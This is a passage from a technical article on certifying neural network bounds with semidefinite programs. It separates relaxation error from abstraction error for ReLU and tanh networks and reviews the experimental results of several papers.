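The argument also covers some other networks. Fazlyab and colleagues describe $\max(\alpha z,\beta z)$, which includes the leaky ReLU, exactly by the equation $(y-\alpha z)(y-\beta z)=0$ and the inequalities $y\ge\alpha z$ and $y\ge\beta z$. They also write a controller that clips its output to a fixed range as a ReLU network with two extra layers, so the description of the clipping is exact too.

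When DeepSDP fails to certify a safe ReLU network, the constraints always imply the safety bound, but the SDP fails to prove it.

### Constraints that hold only in total

A moment matrix is an average over points, and the constraints need to hold only for the average. Brown and colleagues trace the relaxation error to this by writing the average as a sum of factors:

$$G=\sum_k v^{(k)}v^{(k)\top},\qquad v^{(k)}=\big(x^{(k)},y^{(k)},\xi^{(k)}\big),\qquad \sum_k\big(\xi^{(k)}\big)^2=1 .$$

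If $\xi^{(k)}$ is not zero, dividing the factor $v^{(k)}$ by it gives one of the points, which has weight $(\xi^{(k)})^2$ in the average.

Let $r=y-z$, which for a real neuron is $\max(0,-z)$. The ReLU conditions become $y\ge0$, $r\ge0$ and $yr=0$. In the SDP, the last condition requires only that the products $y^{(k)}r^{(k)}$ add up to zero. A positive product in one factor can cancel a negative product in another, and then neither factor satisfies the ReLU equation.

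A network with two inputs and two neurons, which Raghunathan and colleagues use to compare relaxations, shows this cancellation. Let

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad -1\le x_1,x_2\le1,$$

and maximise $y_1+y_2$. If both neurons are active, the sum is $2x_1$. If only one is active, the sum is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$. The true value is therefore 2. The SDP returns $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, and its optimal moment matrix is the average of the two points in this table:

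| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $y_1r_1$ | $y_2r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.71 | −0.29 | 0.71 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Point B | 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.71 | −0.29 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs lie in the box, but neither point is a run of the network. On the input $(1,1)$, the correct outputs are 2 and 0. Point A has 1.71 and 0.71, so its first output is below the pre-activation and its second is above the correct value. The averages in the last row still satisfy every ReLU condition.

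No feasible moment matrix does better. In the geometric picture, where each variable is a vector and $\vec e$ stands for the constant 1, the largest value of $y_i$ is $\tfrac12(\|\vec z_i\|+\vec z_i\cdot\vec e)$. Since $\vec z_1=\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ and $\vec z_2=\vec x_1-\vec x_2$, adding the two gives

$$y_1+y_2\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(\|\vec z_1\|+\|\vec z_2\|\big)+\vec x_1\cdot\vec e .$$

The input constraints limit the lengths of $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ to at most 1, so $\|\vec z_1\|^2+\|\vec z_2\|^2=2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2\le4$. The lengths of $\vec z_1$ and $\vec z_2$ therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, and the bound is $\sqrt2+1$.

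The resulting error of about 0.41 is all relaxation error. A linear program that describes each neuron by its triangle returns 3 for the same problem, and its error of 1 is all abstraction error. In example B, by contrast, both factors obeyed the ReLU conditions, and the input's interval constraint was the one that held only on average.

The difference between the two methods grows as layers get wider. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, where each weight is drawn at random from $\{-1,+1\}$, the inputs lie in $[-1,1]^d$ and the objective is the sum of the outputs. They prove that the linear program returns at least $md/2$, while the SDP, with high probability, returns at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. The true value is of the same order as the SDP's bound, because there are inputs that reach the order of each term. At a typical corner of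 the box, each pre-activation has size about $\sqrt d$, so the outputs add up to order $m\sqrt d$. Choosing the sign of each input to match the sum of its outgoing weights gives a total of order $d\sqrt m$. The SDP therefore overestimates the true value by at most a constant factor, however large this random layer is. When $m=d$, the linear program overestimates it by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$.

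### An exact convex program

The cancellation in the table requires negative numbers. If every entry of every factor were nonnegative, the products $y^{(k)}r^{(k)}$ could add up to zero only if each one were zero. Brown and colleagues use this fact to construct a convex program with no relaxation error.

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms $aa^\top$ in which every vector $a$ has only nonnegative entries. To use such matrices, the program must express everything in nonnegative variables. Let $u$ collect

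- $y_i$ and $r_i$ for each neuron,
- the positive and negative parts of each input coordinate,
- a slack variable for each linear inequality that defines the input set, equal to the amount by which the input satisfies it.

The layers and the input set then become linear equations $a_j^\top u=b_j$. With a matrix $U$ in place of the products $uu^\top$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \tilde c^\top u\\ \text{subject to}\quad & a_j^\top u=b_j,\qquad a_j^\top U a_j=b_j^2\quad\text{for every } j,\\ & U[y_ir_i]=0\quad\text{for every neuron } i,\\ & \begin{bmatrix}U&u\\u^\top&1\end{bmatrix}\ \text{completely positive.}\end{aligned}$$

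Here $\tilde c$ is the original objective in the new variables, up to a constant. The product of the two parts of each input coordinate must also be zero.

Each linear equation appears together with its square, so every factor must satisfy the equation individually. The linear equation sets the average of $a_j^\top u$ over the factors to $b_j$, and the squared equation sets the average of $(a_j^\top u)^2$ to $b_j^2$. Therefore $a_j^\top u$ has zero variance and equals $b_j$ at every point in the average. Complete positivity makes the entries of each factor nonnegative, so the points satisfy all the inequalities. The products $y_ir_i$ are then nonnegative too, and since they add up to zero, each is zero.

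Every factor with $\xi^{(k)}\ne0$ therefore comes from a real run of the network. A factor with $\xi^{(k)}=0$ must be a direction in which one can move forever without violating the constraints, and because the input set is bounded, the only such direction is zero. The optimal $u$ is therefore an average of real runs, so its objective value cannot exceed that of the best run. Brown and colleagues derive this result from a more general theorem that Samuel Burer published in 2009.

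Verification is still hard even though the program is convex. Every constraint is linear except the last line, which requires complete positivity, so all the difficulty comes from that condition. Zhang and colleagues note that even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Mixed-integer programming handles the same difficulty by branching on which neurons are active. The completely positive program has the advantage that one can weaken its single hard condition without changing its description of the network.

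### Doubly nonnegative matrices

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries, so the natural way to weaken the constraint is to require only these two properties. A matrix with both is called doubly nonnegative. Optimising over such matrices gives the stricter SDP mentioned earlier, which is the ordinary program with added linear inequalities that keep the entries nonnegative.

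Every doubly nonnegative matrix up to size $4\times4$ is completely positive, but larger ones may have no factorisation into nonnegative vectors. Even a small network needs a larger matrix, so relaxation error can remain. The argument about the squared equations still applies because it doesn't depend on the signs of the factors, so every factor satisfies the network's linear equations. The inequalities again hold only in total over the factors.

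The sign condition still tightens the certificate in the two-neuron example. The product $r_1r_2$ is about −0.21 at both points in the table, so the matrix has a negative entry and the new program excludes it. No other matrix attains $1+\sqrt2$, so the certified value must fall below that.

In example B, where $y=\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,2]$, the sign condition removes the entire relaxation error. The upper and lower ends of the interval have slack variables $2-x$ and $x+1$, so the lifted program now contains the inequalities $y(2-x)\ge0$ and $r(x+1)\ge0$. With $r=y-x$, the distance between the true value and the objective is

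$$\tfrac43-\big(2y-\tfrac43x\big)=\tfrac43\Big(1-\tfrac y2-r\Big),$$

and the bracket has the certificate

$$1-\tfrac y2-r=\Big(1-\tfrac y2-r\Big)^2+\tfrac14\,y(2-x)+r(x+1)-\tfrac94\,yr .$$

The last term is zero by the ReLU equation and the other three are nonnegative, so the certified value is $\tfrac43$, which is the true value.

Multiplying any two of the linear inequalities gives another valid inequality, but Brown and colleagues show that adding it would not tighten the bound here. The new inequality requires the product of two slack variables to be nonnegative, and this product is already an entry of the matrix. Tighter bounds need stronger conditions on the matrix. Pablo Parrilo's hierarchy of such conditions, from 2000, starts with the doubly nonnegative matrices and approaches the completely positive ones, but the SDPs grow quickly with each level.

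### Cases without relaxation error

For some networks with one hidden layer, even the ordinary SDP is exact. Azuma and colleagues prove this for DeepSDP without the constraints that link pairs of neurons, in three settings: a single neuron, a layer whose input set is an ellipsoid, and a layer whose input set is a box and whose weight matrix is diagonal. Each result has further conditions, which the user can check before solving the SDP. A diagonal weight matrix gives each neuron its own input, so the problem separates into single neurons. The two-neuron example doesn't fit this case because both neurons depend on both inputs. Example B has a single neuron, but the single-neuron result doesn't cover it because its objective involves both the input and the output, and Azuma and colleagues bound only the output.

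*SDP-CROWN* contains a related result in which the objective may include the input. For $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x$ on a ball centred at zero, with one neuron per input coordinate, the SDP is exact for every $c$ and $g$. In one dimension, such a ball is an interval $[-\rho,\rho]$, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that centring the interval at zero removed the relaxation error from example A.

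*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) uses a larger relaxation than the ordinary SDP, with products of up to four variables, and proves it exact under conditions on the objective and on which neurons share inputs. The graph joining neurons that share inputs must be a matching, so each neuron may share inputs with at most one other. These theorems all concern networks with a single hidden layer, and the evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments.

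### Random networks with known true values

In a ReLU network with an exact input set, one can measure the relaxation error by computing the true value with another method and subtracting it from the certified value. Fazlyab and colleagues published the figures for such a comparison in the DeepSDP paper. They drew 100 random networks for each depth, with ten inputs and one output, and let every input vary by 0.2 around 1. Mixed-integer programming supplied the true values. The table gives averages over the 100 networks:

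| Hidden layers | True value | DeepSDP | Relaxation error | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 7.62 |

A second hidden layer raises the relaxation error from about 5% of the true value to about 24%. The linear program's error is much larger at both depths.

The comparison stops at two layers because the mixed-integer solver became too slow. Its average running time rose from 0.04 to 26 seconds, while DeepSDP's rose from 0.8 to 8 seconds. DeepSDP's bounds grow to 11.08, 47.74 and 218.8 for three, four and five layers. Without the true values, we cannot tell how much of this growth comes from relaxation error rather than larger outputs.

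Brown and colleagues tested how much each part of the doubly nonnegative program contributes. They generated 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, drew the weights and biases uniformly from $[-1,1]$, and computed the smallest output for inputs in $[-1,0.1]^2$. Mixed-integer programming again gave the true values. The full doubly nonnegative program was often exact. When they dropped the requirement that the entries be nonnegative, the bounds were off by 243 to $5.1\times10^4$ times the true value. All of this is relaxation error, because products of nonnegative numbers are always nonnegative, so the requirement excludes no actual point.

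Dropping the squared network equations was almost as harmful, with relative errors from 63 to $4\times10^4$. As originally written, DeepSDP and the program of Raghunathan and colleagues replace each pre-activation by $Wx+b$ instead of giving it its own variable, so every factor satisfies the network equations automatically. Brown and colleagues nevertheless list the squared equations among the constraints that both programs leave out. The missing sign conditions are the more relevant difference, and DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons supply only some of them.

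The same experiment included the published methods. DeepSDP was sometimes exact, but the program of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. Both had median errors orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative program, but far smaller than those of the programs with a constraint removed. Brown and colleagues attribute the second difference to the published methods' additional constraints, such as bounds on individual neurons.

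In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to wider networks and to networks with several hidden layers of four neurons, using 100 random networks for each architecture. The ordinary SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. The doubly nonnegative program was exact in all but two instances.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation the program requires. A general-purpose solver works with the whole matrix, and in a separate test on artificial networks it ran out of memory at eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons. They instead write the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons. This smaller problem is not convex, and its solver can stop at a local optimum, whose value may not be a valid bound. Depending on the architecture, the solver found the global optimum of the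 doubly nonnegative program in 84–100% of queries. To confirm that an optimum is global, they search for suitable multipliers, and this search never led them to accept a wrong answer. But it requires solving an SDP as large as the original one, so the complete procedure does not yet scale.

All three experiments used small networks with random weights. Trained weights have much more structure, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the doubly nonnegative program stays exact for larger, trained networks.

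### Trained networks

Published results for trained image classifiers give the number of certified images but not the relaxation errors. If an attack fails to break an image and the SDP fails to certify it, either a better attack would break it or the image is safe and relaxation error prevented the SDP from certifying it.

Raghunathan and colleagues counted such images for three networks trained on MNIST, using 1,000 test images and allowing each pixel to change by 0.1. On two networks with one hidden layer, the attack succeeded on 15% and 18% of the images, and the SDP failed to certify 20% on each, leaving 5% and 2% undecided. On a deeper network, trained only to resist attacks, the attack succeeded on 9% and the SDP failed to certify 18%, leaving 9% undecided. Some of the undecided images may be vulnerable even though this attack failed on them. After the attack, the correct class led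 by an average of 1.2 on the images that the SDP could not certify, compared with 4.5 on those it could.

The 2025 results in *SDP-CROWN* allow for less relaxation error. On a fully connected MNIST network, with input changes of Euclidean length up to 1, a full SDP certified 53% of 200 images and a linear program certified 9%. The attack failed on 54%, so the SDP left only two images undecided. However, the SDP took about 20 minutes per image and was too computationally demanding for the other eight networks in the comparison, all convolutional.

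This result is favourable partly because the experimenters had retrained the networks to limit how fast their outputs can change. The count also depends only on whether each bound is positive. If the correct class leads by 3 in the worst case and the SDP certifies a lead of 0.1, the image counts as certified despite a relaxation error of 2.9.

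## How much is lost by describing tanh and other smooth activations loosely?

A ReLU network has no abstraction error because three quadratic constraints describe each neuron exactly. No finite list of polynomial constraints describes tanh or the sigmoid exactly on an interval. Some abstraction error can therefore remain no matter how strong the relaxation is, and its size depends on how closely the chosen constraints follow the curve.

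### Why tanh has no exact description

Suppose finitely many polynomial constraints described the graph of tanh exactly on some interval. At every point of the graph, at least one of the polynomials would have to be zero, because if every constraint held strictly there, they would all also hold at nearby points off the graph. Since the graph has infinitely many points, one of these finitely many polynomials, a nonzero polynomial $P$, is zero at infinitely many of these points. Tanh is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, so $P(z,\tanh z)=0$ for every real $z$, including those outside the interval.

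But tanh approaches 1 too quickly for that. Let $w=1-\tanh z$, which is never zero and shrinks like $2e^{-2z}$ as $z$ grows. After division by a power of $w$ if necessary, the equation reads

$$q_0(z)+q_1(z)\,w+q_2(z)\,w^2+\dots=0,$$

where the $q_k$ are polynomials and $q_0$ is not the zero polynomial. Every term after the first tends to zero, because exponential decay beats polynomial growth. So $q_0(z)$ would have to tend to zero as well, which no nonzero polynomial does.

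The sigmoid equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, so polynomial constraints cannot describe it exactly either. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) lists softplus and GELU, two other common smooth activations, among the functions that such constraints cannot capture.

Linking several neurons in one constraint or adding auxiliary variables doesn't make the description exact. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, projecting a set defined by finitely many polynomial constraints onto some of its coordinates gives another set of that kind. If such constraints described a tanh network exactly, projecting onto one neuron's non-constant pre-activation and its output would give an exact polynomial description of tanh, which is impossible. The abstracted set of a tanh network therefore always contains points that the network cannot produce,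 unless every pre-activation is constant.

The objective determines whether those points raise the abstracted value. For example, if the objective is the largest output of a single neuron with $z\le u$, the inequality $y\le\tanh(u)$ already gives the exact answer.

Smoothness is not the obstacle. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose smooth activation functions that do have exact quadratic descriptions. Their substitute for softplus is $y=\tfrac z2+\sqrt{c+(\tfrac z2)^2}$ with $c>0$, which is the only nonnegative solution of

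$$y(y-z)=c .$$

With $c=0$ this is the ReLU equation. The substitute for tanh is $y=z/s$, where the auxiliary variable $s$ satisfies $s\ge0$ and $s^2=z^2+1/1.171^2$. This function differs from tanh by at most about 0.04. A network trained with either function has no abstraction error if the input set is described exactly, for the same reason as a ReLU network. For a network already trained with tanh, one has to choose an inexact description.

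### One sector for every neuron

The simplest choice uses two constraints, the same for every neuron:

$$y(z-y)\ge0,\qquad 1-y^2\ge0 .$$

One loose description of tanh combines the sector $[0,1]$ with the requirement that the output lie between −1 and 1. For a positive input $z$, this description permits every output $y$ from 0 to the smaller of $z$ and 1. The upper limit is never more than 0.24 above tanh, but the lower limit can be much further away. At $z=3$, where tanh is 0.995, the description still permits an output of 0.

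The sigmoid needs a sector whose lines meet at $(0,\tfrac12)$ and not at the origin:

$$(y-\tfrac12)(\tfrac14z+\tfrac12-y)\ge0 .$$

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, call this bound very conservative. The bound is the tanh sector after a change of variables, so both have this weakness.

For a single neuron $y=\tanh(z)$ with $-2\le z\le2$, the true maximum of $\tfrac12z-y$ is 0.266, at $z\approx-0.88$. The global sector is a looser description that also permits the point $(z,y)=(2,0)$, so the abstracted maximum is 1.

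### A sector fitted to the pre-activation interval

If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's pre-activation stays between $l$ and $u$, the sector only has to hold there. The ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the graph. It is 1 at zero and falls as $z$ moves away in either direction, so its extremes on an interval are easy to find. The sector formula that Fazlyab and colleagues give for tanh amounts to

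$$\alpha=\min\Big(\frac{\tanh l}{l},\frac{\tanh u}{u}\Big),\qquad
\beta=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } l\le0\le u,\\[2pt] \max\Big(\dfrac{\tanh l}{l},\dfrac{\tanh u}{u}\Big)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the ratio at zero counts as 1.

On $[-2,2]$ this raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.482 without changing the number of constraints. The point $(2,0)$ is no longer permitted, and the abstracted value in the example falls from 1 to 0.5, now attained at $(-1,-1)$.

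Fitting the sector to the interval helps less as the interval widens. On $[-1,1]$ the lower slope is 0.76, but on $[-10,10]$ it is only 0.10, little better than the global sector's 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the relations between neurons, so its intervals tend to get looser in deeper layers, and the fitted sector loosens with them.

### Several sectors at once

Both lines of an ordinary sector pass through the origin, so they cannot follow tanh as it bends. A sector whose lines meet at another point on the graph can also be valid, and combining several such sectors encloses the curve more closely. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate this with three sectors for tanh.

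Newton and Papachristodoulou use two. They choose a point $m>0$ and place the first sector's apex at $(m,\tanh m)$:

$$\big(y-\tanh m-\alpha(z-m)\big)\big(y-\tanh m-\beta(z-m)\big)\le0 .$$

The slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must cover every chord from the apex to another point of the graph. The steepest chord touches the curve at a point $a$ on the other side of zero, where

$$1-\tanh^2a=\frac{\tanh m-\tanh a}{m-a}.$$

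This equation has no closed-form solution, so they solve it numerically. The other line joins the apex to an endpoint of the graph on the interval. They construct the second sector, whose apex is at $-m$, in the same way.

On $[-2,2]$ with $m=1$, the tangent point is $a\approx-0.46$ and the slopes are 0.202 and 0.816. The table compares the descriptions so far, each with the output bounds $-1\le y\le1$:

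| Description | Outputs permitted at $z=1.5$ | Abstracted value of $\tfrac12z-y$ | Abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global sector | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.734 |
| Sector fitted to $[-2,2]$ | 0.723 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.234 |
| Two sectors, $m=1$ | 0.863 to 1 | 0.354 | 0.088 |
| tanh itself | 0.905 | 0.266 | 0 |

More sectors reduce the error further. An apex at $m$ forces $y=\tanh m$ when $z=m$. If the next apex is at $m+h$, then for $z$ between the two, both $y$ and $\tanh z$ lie between $\tanh m$ and $\tanh m+h$, because all the slopes are between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most $h$. Enough apexes make the abstraction error arbitrarily small, but each one adds a constraint at every neuron. The certified value may not fall at the same rate, because the relaxation error may remain.

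For a single known objective, we can reduce the abstraction error with less computation. In the example, the tangent at $z\approx-0.88$ gives the valid inequality $y\ge\tfrac12z-0.267$, which removes almost all of the abstraction error. But inside a network, the combination of $z$ and $y$ that matters at a neuron depends on the later layers and on the output in question, so we rarely know it in advance.

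Newton and Papachristodoulou also let the multipliers be polynomials instead of numbers, which allows more proofs but can reduce only the relaxation error. On a tanh network with twelve layers of five neurons, the polynomial multipliers raised the solving time from 2.0 to 462 seconds.

### Quadratics fitted to samples

A sector's boundary consists of two straight lines, but a general quadratic inequality in $z$ and $y$ can have a curved boundary, such as a hyperbola or a parabola, which can follow the graph's curve. Khalife and colleagues find such inequalities by computer, first generating candidates from sample points and then proving that they hold everywhere on the chosen range.

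A candidate has the form

$$q(z,y)=\theta^\top m(z,y),\qquad m(z,y)=(z^2,\;y^2,\;zy,\;z,\;y,\;1),$$

so the task is to choose the six coefficients in $\theta$. Khalife and colleagues split the range of $z$ into overlapping pieces and fit candidates to each piece separately. For each fit they take

- local points $p_i$ on that piece of the graph,
- global points $p'_j$ on the whole graph,
- exterior points $e_k$ off the graph, which the inequality should exclude.

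They then solve the convex quadratic program

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta\|^2+w_1\sum_i\xi_i+w_2\sum_j\xi'_j+w_3\sum_k\eta_k\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \theta^\top m(p_i)\ge\delta-\xi_i,\qquad \theta^\top m(p'_j)\ge\delta-\xi'_j,\\
& \theta^\top m(e_k)\le-\delta+\eta_k,\qquad \xi_i,\ \xi'_j,\ \eta_k\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The quadratic should be at least $\delta$ on the graph and at most $-\delta$ at the exterior points. One quadratic usually cannot separate all the points, so the variables $\xi_i$, $\xi'_j$ and $\eta_k$ allow violations with a penalty. Exterior points just above the graph lead to a candidate that bounds $y$ from above, and points just below it lead to one that bounds $y$ from below.

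For tanh on the range $[-20,20]$, Khalife and colleagues fit upper bounds on the pieces $[-4,-1.5]$ and $[-2,0]$ and lower bounds on $[-2,-0.7]$ and $[-1.2,-0.5]$, using 5,000 global points and $\delta=0.01$. Since tanh is odd, replacing $(z,y)$ with $(-z,-y)$ in these four candidates gives four more for the positive side. The constraint $1-y^2\ge0$, which needs no fitting, brings the total to nine.

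Nothing so far guarantees that a candidate holds between the sample points, and a certificate that used an invalid one would prove nothing. The second stage therefore looks for a proof. Polynomial methods cannot handle tanh directly, so Khalife and colleagues replace it on each of several intervals $[a,b]$ by a polynomial $p$ with a known error bound $\varepsilon$. The graph then lies inside the strip

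$$a\le z\le b,\qquad -\varepsilon\le y-p(z)\le\varepsilon .$$

Write these four inequalities as $g_1,\dots,g_4\ge0$. To prove that $q\ge0$ on the strip, one looks for polynomials $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_4$ such that

$$\sigma_1,\ \dots,\ \sigma_4\quad\text{and}\quad q-\sum_{j=1}^4\sigma_j g_j\quad\text{are all sums of squares of polynomials.}$$

This is the S-procedure with polynomials as multipliers, and an SDP can search for them. The search involves only two variables and runs once for tanh rather than once for each network. Khalife and colleagues divide the range from −6 to 6 into eight intervals, approximate tanh by a degree-seven polynomial on each, and use a constant beyond that range. Their error bounds also cover rounding in the polynomials' coefficients. A candidate constraint must pass on every interval. If the search fails for a valid candidate, the description loses that constraint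 but stays sound.

Proving the inequality on a strip makes the fitted constraints slightly looser. A useful quadratic that is zero at a point of the graph turns negative just beyond it, still inside the strip, so it fails the test. The fitted curves must therefore keep a small distance from tanh, which the margin $\delta$ provides. The global sector has no such margin and permits only $y=0$ at $z=0$, while the fitted constraints permit a short interval of outputs around zero.

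### The same SDP with two descriptions

Khalife and colleagues measured the gain from the better description by solving the same SDP twice, once with the nine constraints and once with the global sector and output bounds, which they call the generic description. They tested random-weight networks with two outputs and with inputs between −1 and 1. The networks had 10, 20 or 40 inputs, 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, with 100 networks for each of the 27 combinations. Interval arithmetic bounded the pre-activations of every network within $[-20,20]$, so the fitted constraints were valid.

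An upper and a lower bound on each output give an interval. Across the 27 shapes, the generic description produced intervals that were on average 38.7% to 94.8% wider than those from the fitted one. It needed two multipliers per neuron instead of nine and took 40% to 95% less computing time. The table shows eight of the shapes:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Extra width, generic | Time, generic (s) | Time, fitted (s) |
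|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 72.4% | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 94.7% | 0.65 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | 87.7% | 1.28 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | 87.7% | 14.6 | 301 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 38.7% | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 93.3% | 0.84 | 6.29 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | 73.0% | 2.55 | 17.7 |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | 84.4% | 17.6 | 378 |

The extra width generally grew with depth. On the largest networks, the fitted description took about twenty times as long.

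These percentages are not abstraction errors. For any one bound, the true value cancels when we subtract one certified value from the other, which leaves

$$p_{\rm cert}^{\rm gen}-p_{\rm cert}^{\rm fit}=\big(p_{\rm abs}^{\rm gen}-p_{\rm abs}^{\rm fit}\big)+\big(r^{\rm gen}-r^{\rm fit}\big),$$

where $r$ is the relaxation error under each description. The experiment measured the left side. Khalife and colleagues computed neither the abstracted values nor the true values, so the split on the right is unknown.

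The first bracket probably accounts for much of the change, since the generic description lets a neuron output 0 when tanh is close to 1. But the second bracket may also contribute. In example B, adding the chord lowered the certified value without changing the abstracted set, and some of the nine constraints may have a similar effect here. The abstracted value also need not fall for every objective, because the fitted set permits nonzero outputs at $z=0$ and so is not contained in the generic one.

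The results do give a lower limit on abstraction and relaxation error combined. Both certified intervals contain the true one, so any width the fitted description removes from the generic interval was error. When the generic interval is 38.7% wider than the fitted one, at least about 28% of its width is error, and when it is 94.8% wider, at least about 49% is.

The fitted description also leaves a gap. Khalife and colleagues also ran α-CROWN, a fast verifier that encloses each activation function between two lines and adjusts their slopes. On networks with 10 inputs and six layers of 16 neurons, its intervals were on average 24.5% narrower than those from the fitted SDP. Since α-CROWN's intervals are also valid, about a quarter of the SDP's interval was excess. On networks with 64 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were instead up to 26.6% wider.

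The comparison also omits intermediate descriptions, such as a sector fitted to each neuron's interval, which would have needed no more multipliers than the global sector used as the baseline. Such a sector might have achieved part of the improvement with little extra computation, particularly in early layers, where the intervals tend to be narrow. The fitted constraints were the same for every neuron, so fitting them to each neuron's own interval might tighten the bounds further.

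The weights in this benchmark were random. Khalife and colleagues also tested a trained tanh controller with 27 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, but compared the fitted description only with other verifiers. Its bounds were about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's on average. The gain from replacing the generic description on a trained network has not been measured.

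## Which of the two errors does an added constraint reduce?

The certified intervals shrank when Khalife and colleagues replaced one description of tanh with another, but nobody can tell which error fell because the two descriptions allow different points. For many constraints that verifiers add in practice, a short test shows which error the constraint reduces, without computing the abstracted value.

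### The redundancy test

Suppose a certificate uses the constraints $q_1\ge0,\dots,q_m\ge0$, and we add another one, $q\ge0$. If $q\ge0$ already holds at every point of the abstracted set, the new constraint is redundant. The abstracted set stays the same, and so do the abstracted value and the abstraction error. The certified value cannot rise, because the solver may always give the new constraint a multiplier of zero. Writing $r_{\rm old}$ and $r_{\rm new}$ for the relaxation errors before and after, we get

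$$p_{\rm cert}^{\rm old}-p_{\rm cert}^{\rm new}=r_{\rm old}-r_{\rm new}\ \ge 0 .$$

Any improvement from a redundant constraint is therefore a cut in relaxation error.

Many redundant constraints do not improve the bound. If $q=\sum_i\lambda_iq_i+s$ with $\lambda_i\ge0$ and a quadratic $s$ that is nonnegative everywhere, we can substitute the right-hand side for $q$ in any certificate and obtain the same bound from the old constraints $q_i\ge0$ alone. A useful redundant constraint must follow from the old ones by an argument that the S-procedure cannot reproduce. The usual argument is multiplication. If $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$, then $ab\ge0$, but $ab$ generally cannot be written as a nonnegative weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a nonnegative quadratic.

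A constraint that is not redundant shrinks the abstracted set, which can change both errors and can even raise the relaxation error. In the earlier network with $y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ on the box $[-1,1]^2$, the true maximum of $y_1+y_2$ is 2. With triangles alone the bound is 3, and the excess is all abstraction error. Adding the ReLU equation removes the abstraction error, but the bound falls only to $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, because the moment matrix that attains this value also satisfies the triangles' upper sides. The relaxation error therefore rises from 0 to 0.41 even though the bound improves, so tracking the relaxation error alone would be misleading.

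### Slope constraints between neurons

DeepSDP can link any two neurons by requiring the chord between their points on the activation function's graph to have a slope between 0 and 1. With $r_i=y_i-z_i$, the constraint is

$$(y_i-y_j)(r_i-r_j)\le0,$$

and multiplying it out gives

$$y_ir_i+y_jr_j-y_ir_j-y_jr_i\ \le\ 0 .$$

For exactly described ReLUs, the first two products are zero, which leaves $y_ir_j+y_jr_i\ge0$. The description also contains $y\ge0$ and $r\ge0$ for every neuron, so this inequality holds at every point of the abstracted set. Slope constraints are therefore redundant for these ReLUs and can only reduce relaxation error.

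In their experiments, all on ReLU networks, Fazlyab and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they dropped the links between neurons in the same layer. Links between different layers helped, especially in deep networks. They call most of the links redundant, by which they mean that most did not tighten the bound. In the sense used here, all the links are redundant, including those that helped.

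In a tanh network, the slope constraint can reduce abstraction error, whereas in a ReLU network it reduces only relaxation error. The sector $[0,1]$ permits the point $(z,y)=(1,1)$ at one tanh neuron and $(2,0)$ at another, but the slope constraint forbids the pair because the chord between them has slope −1. In an extreme case, two tanh neurons receive the same pre-activation $x\in[-1,1]$, and the objective is to maximise $y_1-y_2$. The true value is 0, but the two sectors permit $x=1$, $y_1=1$, $y_2=0$, so the abstracted and certified values are both 1. Since $z_1=z_2$, the slope constraint becomes $(y_1-y_2)^2\le0$, which forces the outputs to be equal. This lowers both values to 0 and removes an abstraction error of 1.

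The expansion also shows that a slope constraint links two ReLUs rather weakly. It requires only the sum $y_ir_j+y_jr_i$ to be nonnegative, although each product is nonnegative by itself, and so are $y_iy_j$ and $r_ir_j$. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that slope constraints add nothing to a certificate that contains all these products, even in the version that an SDP solver can handle.

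The two-neuron network illustrates the difference. In the SDP's solution, with value $1+\sqrt2$, the average of $y_1r_2+y_2r_1$ is 1. The slope constraint already holds with room to spare, and adding it changes nothing. The constraint $r_1r_2\ge0$, which the doubly nonnegative program includes, does exclude this solution, and with it the certified value drops to $4/\sqrt3\approx2.31$. The certificate is

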